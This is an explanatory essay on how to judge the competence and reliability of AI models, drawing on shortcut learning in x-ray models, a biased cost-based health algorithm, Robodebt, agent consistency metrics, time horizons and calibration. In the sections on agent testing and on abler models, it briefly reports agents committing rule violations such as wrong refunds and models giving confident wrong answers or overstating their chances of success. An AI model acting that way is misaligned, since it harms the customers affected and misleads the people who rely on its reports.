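The test for attempts has limits too. In translation, almost any change to a sentence matters, so a tester may find no irrelevant changes to make. The test also cannot distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, and Harding and Sharadin accept that testers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

### Whether competence is just reliability under another name

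Sosa defines competence as a disposition to succeed reliably, and Harding and Sharadin require reliable success among attempts. A sceptic could say that competence is therefore just a truth ratio for a favourable class of situations. On this view, the insurer could add a row for "claims in suitable conditions" to its table and stop using the word "competence".

The sceptic is partly right. A model that never succeeded reliably under any conditions would have no ability. "Suitable conditions" also can't mean whatever conditions the model happens to succeed in. By that definition, a stopped clock would be competent to tell the time whenever the time matched its display. People have to specify the conditions before they see the results, just as the insurer had to define its classes in advance.

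Even so, a record of past cases cannot replace a claim about what the model would do in suitable conditions, which may never have occurred. A new model with no record may have the ability, and the clinic's model kept its ability while the laboratory was sending bad data.

Testers can sometimes create the missing conditions. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for models that handle images as well as text. It breaks a task into steps and defines the capability for a step as:

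Capability = P(step correct | do(earlier results = a))

The "do" means the tester sets the earlier results instead of waiting for the model to produce them. The tester can leave them alone, supply correct ones or supply wrong ones. The paper calls the resulting success rates natural, intrinsic and resilience capability.

Suppose a model has to find a fracture on a scan and then decide whether it needs surgery. It makes the right decision for 60% of patients when it works alone, and for 95% when the tester marks the fracture first. The hospital should expect 60% in ordinary use. The gap between the figures shows that the model is good at deciding about surgery but bad at finding fractures, which can't be seen from the 60% alone.

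A truth ratio also leaves out why the successes occurred. Suppose two models classify the same 950 of the insurer's 1,000 past claims correctly, one by applying the terms of the policy and the other by storing the old decisions. Only the model that applies the terms is likely to do well on new claims. Harding and Sharadin point out that this difference can disappear in a closed setting. If an auctioneer only shows Kevin vases that Kevin has memorised, he can detect forgeries there, even though he has no general ability to do so. Most decision systems keep receiving new cases, so why they succeeded in the past affects what their users should expect.

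### X-ray models that learned the wrong signs

*Shortcut learning* occurs when a model becomes accurate by using features that correlate with the right answer in its data but not in other settings. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied this in models that detect COVID-19 from chest x-rays. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses their work to describe a hospital that trains such a model on public data. The x-rays of patients without COVID-19 come from a US National Institutes of Health collection, and those of patients with it come from a collection on GitHub.

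In data like these, a model can identify COVID-19 cases by detecting which collection an x-ray came from. The two collections differed in several ways unrelated to the disease, such as how much space was visible above the patient's shoulders. Training strengthens any pattern that reduces errors, whether or not it has medical meaning. Testing the model on x-rays held back from the same collections doesn't expose the problem, because those x-rays contain the same differences. The hospital's model therefore performs very well in testing and less well on x-rays from elsewhere.

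DeGrave and colleagues used explanation techniques, which estimate how much each part of an image affects the output, to find features the models might be relying on. They then created images that combined healthy lungs with background features from COVID-19 patients, and the models did worse on them. These estimates can mislead, but changing the image and observing the output is a more direct test. The models used more than the background, so they may have had some real ability to detect the disease, but nobody could tell how much from their test scores.

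### Correct outputs that could easily have been wrong

Vandenburgh argues that people should trust a model, in the sense of believing its outputs without looking further, only if they are in a position to know that the outputs are true. An accurate model may not put them in that position. In his view, a shortcut can therefore matter even if it leads to no errors in practice, though a defender of reliabilism might disagree.

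He compares such a model to a clock that stopped at 8:14. Someone who happens to look at it at 8:14 has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but doesn't know the time. Another comparison comes from a debate about legal evidence, in which a company runs 80% of a city's buses and an unidentified bus causes a crash. Blaming the company would be right more often than not, but the figure isn't directly connected to who caused this crash, and it isn't enough to justify punishing the company. A model may be reliable in much the same way, like the rule that refers nobody and is still right about most of the clinic's patients.

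Vandenburgh uses what philosophers call the *safety condition*, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. For a model, this means that its output must also be correct in similar situations where it would return the same output. Suppose a model correctly identifies a gull in front of water. A tester then replaces the gull with a warbler and keeps the background. If the model still returns "gull", its original output was correct but unsafe. The model might still have an excellent record, since gulls are often near water.

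Similarity between situations is hard to define exactly. A hospital could compare x-rays pixel by pixel, but many pixels would change if the patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, even though the situation would be almost the same. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's x-ray with a copy of a COVID-19 patient's, the pixels would match exactly, although the situations would be very different. Buijsman's local version of reliability had the same difficulty.

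A model can meet the safety condition even if it uses an irrelevant feature. In Vandenburgh's example, a model has to report x from two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and returns 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is always 0, and when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The calculation uses y, but y can never make the answer wrong, so the outputs are safe.

Safety also depends on the surroundings. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. The detector's diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct diagnosis is unsafe because the detector could easily have been examining a patient with SARS instead. Similarly, a model doesn't have to withstand every possible attempt to deceive it, as long as such attempts are unlikely where people use it.

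This standard is too strict for some decisions. The clinic doesn't know that any particular patient it refers is ill, but the referral is still reasonable because a colonoscopy can find out more. The standard fits better when the clinic sends someone home and stops looking. But about one in 80 of those patients has the disease, and if their situation counted as similar to that of every other patient sent home, none of the clinic's reassurances would be safe.

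Vandenburgh can answer that an error counts as a nearby possibility only if it is likely enough, as he does when discussing the SARS patients. But this brings safety close to a truth ratio for a narrow class of cases. His argument mainly adds to reliabilism the demand that a system use the right features. A reliabilist could say that this demand would make no difference to the error rate if the surroundings never changed, but the x-ray models show why a hospital shouldn't count on that. Vandenburgh also notes that people can reasonably object when a decision about them uses the wrong features.

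### A good prediction of the wrong thing

A model can use sensible features and predict its target well, and still be bad at the job people give it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care to people with complex needs. The model scored each patient by predicting how much their care would cost in the coming year, based on the previous year's insurance claims. Race was not one of the inputs.

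The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' costs and health.

Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, so the score predicted cost well. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had poorer access to care. Because the model used cost to measure need, it underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers calculated that choosing equally ill patients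 regardless of race would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The company that made the model repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. The company and the researchers then tried a score that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%. New York's health and financial regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the model, to investigate.

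In Sosa's terms, the archer was skilled and the conditions were good, but the target was wrong. Testing the model on new patients would not have revealed the problem if the testers had compared its scores only with costs. Harding and Sharadin's account can accommodate this kind of mistake because it requires testers to choose what counts as success and to ask whether that choice matches the ability they care about. Need is also difficult to measure. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so patients who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are.

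### The domain of competence

Once people have identified the right task, they still have to find the model's *domain of competence*, the range of cases and conditions in which it has the ability to do that task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for this range by sorting test items into "capability slices", groups with similar conditions. It defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour across one or more slices. A single failure is not enough to show a gap, because the wording may have been ambiguous, the model's output may vary by chance, or the marking software may have misread the answer.

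Slices would not have helped the clinic much with the man on steroids, because it had followed up only four such patients. He was outside the model's domain of competence even though each of his inputs was within the range the model had received before.

Sosa calls a successful shot *fully apt* when the archer also judges well whether it is within her ability, and that judgement guides her. A hunter can wait for a better shot. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), he points out that a competition archer has almost no such choice. When her turn comes, she must shoot whatever the distance and the light, and however tired she is. The clinic's model is in a similar position, since it returns a score for every patient.

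In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate their own competence by predicting, before proposing an answer, whether they could answer a question. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of question, and the predicted probability of success rose when the input included a relevant source. On new kinds of task the predictions were still partly useful, but the probabilities no longer matched the success rates well. This is a serious weakness, because users most need to know the limits of a model's ability when the task is new.

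In 2025 Barkan, Black and Sourbut reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that all the models they tested overestimated their chances of success, though most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they went along.

Such estimates can also share the model's blind spots. The clinic could fit a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. But if the second model received the same inputs, it would also have no information about steroids and would predict that the man's score could be trusted.

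## Reliability as repeatable and lasting performance

If the clinic entered the details of the man on steroids a hundred times, the model would return 0.02 every time. It is reliable in this sense, although it has no ability to judge his case. People also call something reliable if it keeps working for a long time. Psychologists who design tests measure the first kind of reliability, engineers measure the second, and current tests of AI agents borrow from both.

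### The same result on a second test

Psychometrics is the science of measuring abilities and other mental traits. Its classical theory splits the score a person gets on a test into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The "true score" is the average the person would get over many attempts if practice and tiredness had no effect. Despite its name, it may be a poor measure of the ability that interests the tester. The error is whatever makes one attempt differ from this average, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

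reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

If the marks in an exam have a variance of 100 and chance accounts for 20 of it, the exam's reliability is 0.8. Nobody can observe a true score, so testers often estimate reliability by giving the same people the test twice and correlating the two sets of scores.

A high reliability coefficient does not show that a test measures the right thing, which psychometricians treat as a separate question of *validity*. A vocabulary test sold as a test of leadership could rank people in the same order every month even if its scores had no correlation with leadership. Random error does limit validity, because scores that vary randomly cannot correlate closely with anything else. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with any other measure can be no higher than the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability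 of 0.64 can have a correlation of at most 0.8.

The result also depends on what the tester repeats. The clinic's model is a fixed formula, so entering the same numbers again always gives the same score. Taking a second blood sample the next day would be a harder test, because blood markers and laboratory measurements vary. If a patient scored 0.12 on Monday and 0.08 on Tuesday, the clinic would refer him on only one of those days, even though the software worked the same way both times.

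### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a fixed rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and the rule was wrong for many of them. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used the scheme to recover welfare payments that it believed people should not have received. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had income figures from employers, but these often covered a whole year. If the two sets of figures didn't match and the person supplied no payslips or other evidence, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income.

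In an invented example, a woman claims benefits for 13 fortnights while she has no work, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight, so it treats her as having failed to report $1,000 of income in each fortnight she was on benefits. It then sends her a demand for repayment, although she had correctly reported earning nothing in those fortnights.

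Running the claimant's case again would produce the same debt, and anyone with the same records would get the same demand, so a retest would have found nothing wrong. The rule gave the right answer for people with steady incomes, but it could be wrong for people with irregular work, which is a common reason for claiming benefits.

In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging might not comply with social security law. In 2021, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. According to the Royal Commission's figures, the government had expected to save about A$4.8 billion, but the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

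Uniformity had allowed one mistake to affect so many people, but it also made the mistake easier to correct. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could look for every debt that relied on averaging and refund the money. If thousands of officials had each made different mistakes, it would have had to reopen the cases one by one.

### Working without failure for a stated time

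The engineers' definition of reliability is about performing without failure for a stated time in stated conditions. In the simplest model, a system that is still working always has the same chance of failing in the next hour, however long it has already run. If failures occur at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through t hours without one is:

R(t) = e^(−λt)

Suppose the insurer's claims software fails once in 1,000 hours on average, so that λ is 0.001. Its chance of running for a day without failure is e^(−0.024), or 97.6%. Its chance of running for 30 days is e^(−0.72), or 49%. A reliability figure therefore means little without the period it covers. The average time between failures can also mislead, because the software has only a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failure.

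The constant rate is a simplification. New machines often fail because of manufacturing faults, and old ones wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but it can fail when it receives an input that its developers didn't plan for. Its failure rate therefore depends on how people use it and could rise when the insurer starts receiving more foreign claims, even if nobody changes the code.

Rabanser and colleagues explain why this definition is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by unsafe steps, and people would disagree about whether that counts as a failure. It may also encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software and data around it keep changing, so an engineer has no fixed mix of tasks over which to calculate λ.

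They still think engineering can help. Standards in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries share several concerns, and testers can already measure how agents perform on these without an agreed definition of failure. Software engineers also counted defects before they developed formal models of reliability.

### Two agents that succeed 60% of the time

The average success rate doesn't show how an agent's successes are spread over tasks and attempts. Suppose the insurer tests two agents. Agent A always solves the same 6 tasks in 10 and never solves the other 4. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Two measures show the difference. *Pass^k* is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one does.

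| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All five attempts succeed (pass^5) | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Agent B has a 0.6^5 ≈ 0.08 chance of succeeding on all five attempts and a 1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 0.99 chance of succeeding at least once. For Agent A, both figures stay at 0.60 because extra attempts don't change its results.

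Which agent is better depends on what the user can do with several attempts. A programmer with automatic tests could run Agent B five times and keep a version that passes, which would solve almost every task. The insurer cannot do this if it has no quick way to tell a correct decision from a wrong one. With Agent B, it might pay one claim and reject an identical one the next day.

Agent A's mistakes are easier to manage if the insurer can identify which claims cause them and send those claims to its staff. But a repeatable mistake may be worse for a customer, because if Agent A wrongly rejects her claim, it will reject it again each time she resubmits it.

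Real agents usually fall between these two. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer service requests. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that on τ-bench's retail tasks GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeded on 61% of single attempts but on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. The second figure would have been about 2% if the model had behaved like Agent B, with a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had behaved like Agent A. The model could evidently solve some tasks dependably and others only occasionally.

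### Fifteen models, tested in four ways

Rabanser and colleagues looked for what the safety standards of different industries had in common, and used this to build a larger set of twelve measures covering four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
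| Robustness | Does it still succeed when irrelevant details change or a tool fails? | Tool faults, changes of data format, rewording of instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm could result? | Compliance, severity of violations |

This study uses "reliability" more broadly than psychologists or engineers do. Consistency is close to the psychometric sense. Predictability concerns the confidence a model assigns to its outputs, which other researchers treat as a separate subject. Someone who reads that an agent became "more reliable" in the study therefore needs to know which dimension improved.

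#### How the scores work

For outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times and finds p, the share of runs that succeed. The score is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, because the outcome never changes, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The measure is meant to be separate from ability, so the score should be read alongside the success rate.

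Agent A scores 1. Agent B's true score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04, but a test with only five runs per task will make it look more consistent than it is. Agent B will sometimes succeed or fail in all five runs by luck, and either result scores 1 for that task. Its expected score is therefore 0.23. Adding more tasks would not remove the excess, which comes from the small number of runs per task. Multiplying the estimated variance by 5/4, the usual statistical correction for five observations, would remove it.

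The other consistency measures compare how an agent worked in each run. One measures whether it took the same kinds of action, and another whether it took them in the same order. A third measures how much its use of resources, such as cost and time, varied. It divides the standard deviation for each resource by the mean, averages the results and calculates e to the power of minus that average. If every standard deviation were half the mean, the agent would score e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

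Robustness is the success rate after a change divided by the success rate before it, capped at 1. If an agent solves 80% of tasks with the original instructions and 60% after someone rewords them, it scores 0.75. The ratio can be used to compare agents of different ability, although an agent that fell from 8% to 6% would also score 0.75.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, which ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall figure, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score can hide them too, since an agent that behaved perfectly 99% of the time and caused the worst kind of harm in the remaining 1% would score 0.99.

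#### What the tests involved

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from the GAIA test that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The second was the airline section of τ-bench, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

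Each agent tried every task five times. Where the software allowed it, the testers turned off the randomness in how a model chooses its words, leaving only small variations caused by the computers running it. For the robustness tests, another language model rewrote each instruction in five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. The testers also made tools fail and changed the format of data, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently. They asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and used a language model to check whether the agent had broken any rules.

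#### What the tests found

Over the two years of releases, success rates rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and hardly visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest the difference may be because τ-bench gives agents a limited set of actions, whereas GAIA lets them search the open web, where more can go wrong.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. One possible reason is that larger models can tackle a task in more ways, which gives their runs more room to vary. Consistent failure may also explain part of it, since some models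 became more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, where they rarely succeeded.

The comparison is also harder because users can't turn off the randomness in models that work through a problem at length before answering, which include several of the most capable. The study ran these models with their usual settings, so some of their variation may come from randomness that the testers had turned off in other models.

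In the robustness tests, most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Rewording had a stronger effect on GAIA than on τ-bench. A slightly misread request on τ-bench still leads to one of a few possible actions, but on the web it can send an agent on an entirely different search.

The good results with failing tools may reflect an easy test. The testers gave each tool use a 20% chance of a fault, but after a fault their published code retries the operation up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would face a lasting failure in about 2% of uses. Outages in real systems can last much longer.

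Predictability results were mixed. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but the ability to separate successes from failures improved only on τ-bench. The newest models also committed fewer safety violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe ones were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software framework for each, and that a different framework could change the results. The τ-bench results use only 26 airline tasks, so small differences between models there deserve little weight. The best-supported finding is the general one that a single success rate leaves out differences that matter in use.

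### How long a task an agent can finish

An agent may succeed repeatedly at short tasks and still fail at long ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with *time horizons*. It records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it reaches 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours, not that the agent works for two hours.

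The philosopher Toby Ord applied the engineers' constant failure rate to these results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that a long task may be like a chain of steps in which one unrecovered mistake ruins the whole. The chance of success would then halve each time the task became longer by a fixed amount, as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task:

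chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The horizon shortens quickly as the required success rate rises. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about 97 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over 4 minutes.

METR's own measurements show a bigger gap between the two horizons. The table gives its estimates from around the time each model came out.

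| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | Any | | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour | About 15 minutes | About 25% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a slightly shorter 80% horizon, so the better choice depended on how often the user could accept failure. These estimates are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

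METR has since revised its tasks and figures. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR had reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks are no longer adequate for measuring the newest models.

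One reason for the gap may be that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each group. Across all tasks, the 50% horizon would be about 97 minutes and the 80% horizon about 20 minutes, or roughly a fifth as long. The harder tasks quickly pull the overall success rate below 80%, and the easier ones then slow its decline.

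A horizon cannot show whether an agent resembles Agent A or Agent B. Khanal and colleagues point out that a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could come from a method that works consistently on half of them, or from an agent that sometimes succeeds and sometimes collapses on the same task. A tester has to compare repeated runs of the same task to tell which.

There is also evidence that failures don't arrive at a constant rate during a run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys research on agents that carry out long tasks. In one study it covers, coding agents showed measurable signs of strain before they failed, which would not happen if each step carried the same independent risk. In another, Vending-Bench, agents ran a simulated vending machine business. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a confused loop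 and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to how full the model's working memory was. The survey treats a constant error rate as a useful starting assumption, not an established law.

Khanal and colleagues tested how the success rates of ten publicly downloadable models change with task length. They used 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model tried each task three times with each of two software frameworks, giving more than 23,000 runs. With the simpler framework, the average success rate on one attempt fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest.

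They argue that success rates fall faster with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to build on it. Their calculation treats a long task, of 30 minutes to two hours, as four times the length of a short one. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so it should have completed 0.758^4, or 33%, of the long ones, but it completed only 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. Mistral 24B, for example, completed 63% rather than the predicted 30% or so. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, so the results don't show that the failure rate generally rises as a task goes on.

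Human time is also an imperfect measure of task length for an agent. A document-processing task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person the same time may need 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, the models' average fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. The insurer would therefore learn more from a test on its own kind of work than from a general time horizon.

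### Whether abler models become more reliable

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared successive models from three families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The later models gave more correct answers overall but still made mistakes on questions that people find easy. Users could not identify a level of difficulty below which the answers were safe to accept. Earlier models often avoided answering hard questions, while later ones more often gave plausible but wrong answers. "Reliable" here mostly meant that people could tell where errors would occur. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-4, released in 2023, so the results describe an earlier stage of the technology.

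Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeded would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could state complete confidence in every answer without being wrong. They still defend measuring reliability separately, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep creating harder tests. As long as some failures remain, two models with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed group of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while the other may fail on different tasks each time.

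Their reply is convincing for agents like A and B, but the room for such differences shrinks as the success rate rises. At an average of 60%, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. At 95%, its true value cannot fall below 0.81, because an agent that succeeds so often cannot vary much. So the measure partly depends on ability, and greater ability eventually forces it upwards.

The argument about harder tests is also less relevant to someone with a fixed job to do. The insurer's claims don't get harder because researchers have written new questions. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete a 30-minute task 71% of the time. That rises to 93% with a five-hour horizon and 98% with a 20-hour horizon. A more capable agent should therefore be more reliable on work that stays the same, as long as that work resembles the tasks used to measure its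 horizon.

A high success rate on a single case may not be enough when an agent handles many. If an agent has an independent 98% chance of handling each claim correctly, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.98^50, or 36%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore distinguish agents whose work a person checks from those that act alone. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can make good use of an assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten, but the same failure rate might be unacceptable in an agent that sends out refunds without review.

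Khanal and colleagues offer another kind of evidence that ability and reliability need not rise together. They rank models for "capability" by their success on the shortest tasks and for "reliability" by their success on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air came first in capability, with 94.9%, but fourth in reliability, with 66.7%. Mistral 24B came eighth in capability and fifth in reliability. However, the same four models took the top four places in both rankings, and their scores on short tasks were too close to tell which was best.

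The second ranking measures endurance, meaning how well a model performs as tasks get longer, which is closer to the engineers' sense of reliability. It doesn't measure repeatability either, because it uses the success rate on single attempts and so would score Agents A and B the same.

Khanal and colleagues also compared how much each model's results varied on longer and shorter tasks. The four strongest models had the highest ratios of long-task to short-task variance, about 2.4 to 2.6, which they interpret as a sign of capability rather than instability. But the variance of a success-or-failure result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is small when nearly every attempt succeeds and largest when half do. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 94% on the shorter tasks to 83% on the longer ones, and this alone would have multiplied its variance by about 2.4. The ratio is therefore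 weak evidence of whether a model would get the same result if it tried a task again.

The clearest reversal is between two models in the middle of the rankings. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks and Llama 3.3 70B completed 74.7%, so a buyer who tested only the shortest tasks would have had no reason to prefer Llama. On tasks that take a person two hours or more, Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time and Qwen 34.3%.

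## The confidence a model attaches to a single output

A buyer can use Llama 3.3 70B's 54.5% success rate on long tasks to estimate roughly how many of her tasks it will complete, but not to determine whether it has completed a particular one. Many models attach a number to each output that seems to show whether that output is correct. The clinic's model gave the man on steroids a score of 0.02, which seems to mean 98% confidence that he did not have the disease. A language model can similarly attach a percentage to an answer.

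A model's confidence in an output may be too high or too low for how often similar outputs are right. It may also be about as high for wrong outputs as for right ones, so the user cannot use it to tell them apart.

### Two forecasters

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities agree with what happens. In symbols:

P(Y = 1 | score = a) = a

Y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The formula has to hold for every score a that the model gives, so 30% of the patients who score 0.3 should have the disease. For a language model's stated confidence, Y is 1 if the answer is correct.

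*Discrimination* is how well the scores separate ill patients from healthy ones, or how well stated confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, as in the sepsis studies. For stated confidence, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

Suppose 100 patients come to a clinic and 20 of them are ill. Forecaster A gives every patient a 0.2 probability of being ill. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to 25 patients, of whom 15 are ill, and 0.3 to the other 75, of whom 5 are ill.

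Forecaster A gives every patient a score of 0.2, and 20% of them are ill, so it is perfectly calibrated. But because the scores are all the same, its AUC is 0.5 and the scores don't help the clinic decide whom to refer. Forecaster B is badly calibrated, since only 60% of the patients it scores at 0.9 are ill, and under 7% of those it scores at 0.3. But the small group it scores at 0.9 includes three quarters of the ill patients. Of the 1,600 possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, the ill patient has the higher score in 1,050 and the same score in 500. Ties count as half, so B's AUC is (1,050 + 250) ÷ 1,600, or 0.81.

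The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A's Brier score is 0.16 and B's is 0.17, so a buyer who compared only these figures would choose A.

The ranking reverses once the clinic corrects B's numbers. If it relabels 0.9 as 0.6 and 0.3 as 0.067, B becomes calibrated and its Brier score falls to 0.107. New labels can't improve A in this way, because every patient would still get the same one. Miscalibration is therefore easier to repair than poor discrimination, as long as the clinic has enough past outcomes to work out the right labels and its patients don't change much.

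### What goes into a Brier score

In 1973 Allan Murphy, the forecasting specialist, showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the clinic groups its patients by score. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's score and the share of that group who are ill. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, which is 20% here. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by the share who are not ill, or 0.2 × 0.8. It depends only on the patients, so it is the same for every forecaster.

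| | AUC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Forecaster B | 0.81 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| Forecaster B, relabelled | 0.81 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.160 | 0.107 |

"Reliability" in this formula measures miscalibration, so a higher value is worse. A forecast system that the Met Office would call perfectly reliable scores zero.

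The Brier score also rewards honest numbers. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is lowest when the probability they state equals the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Statisticians call a measure with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

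Another common measure, the *expected calibration error* (ECE), covers calibration alone. A tester sorts outputs into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs. B's ECE is 0.25 and A's is 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that anyone can push the ECE towards zero by always stating the overall accuracy, which is A's method. A low ECE is therefore a good sign only alongside some evidence of discrimination. The result also depends on where the tester draws the bands.

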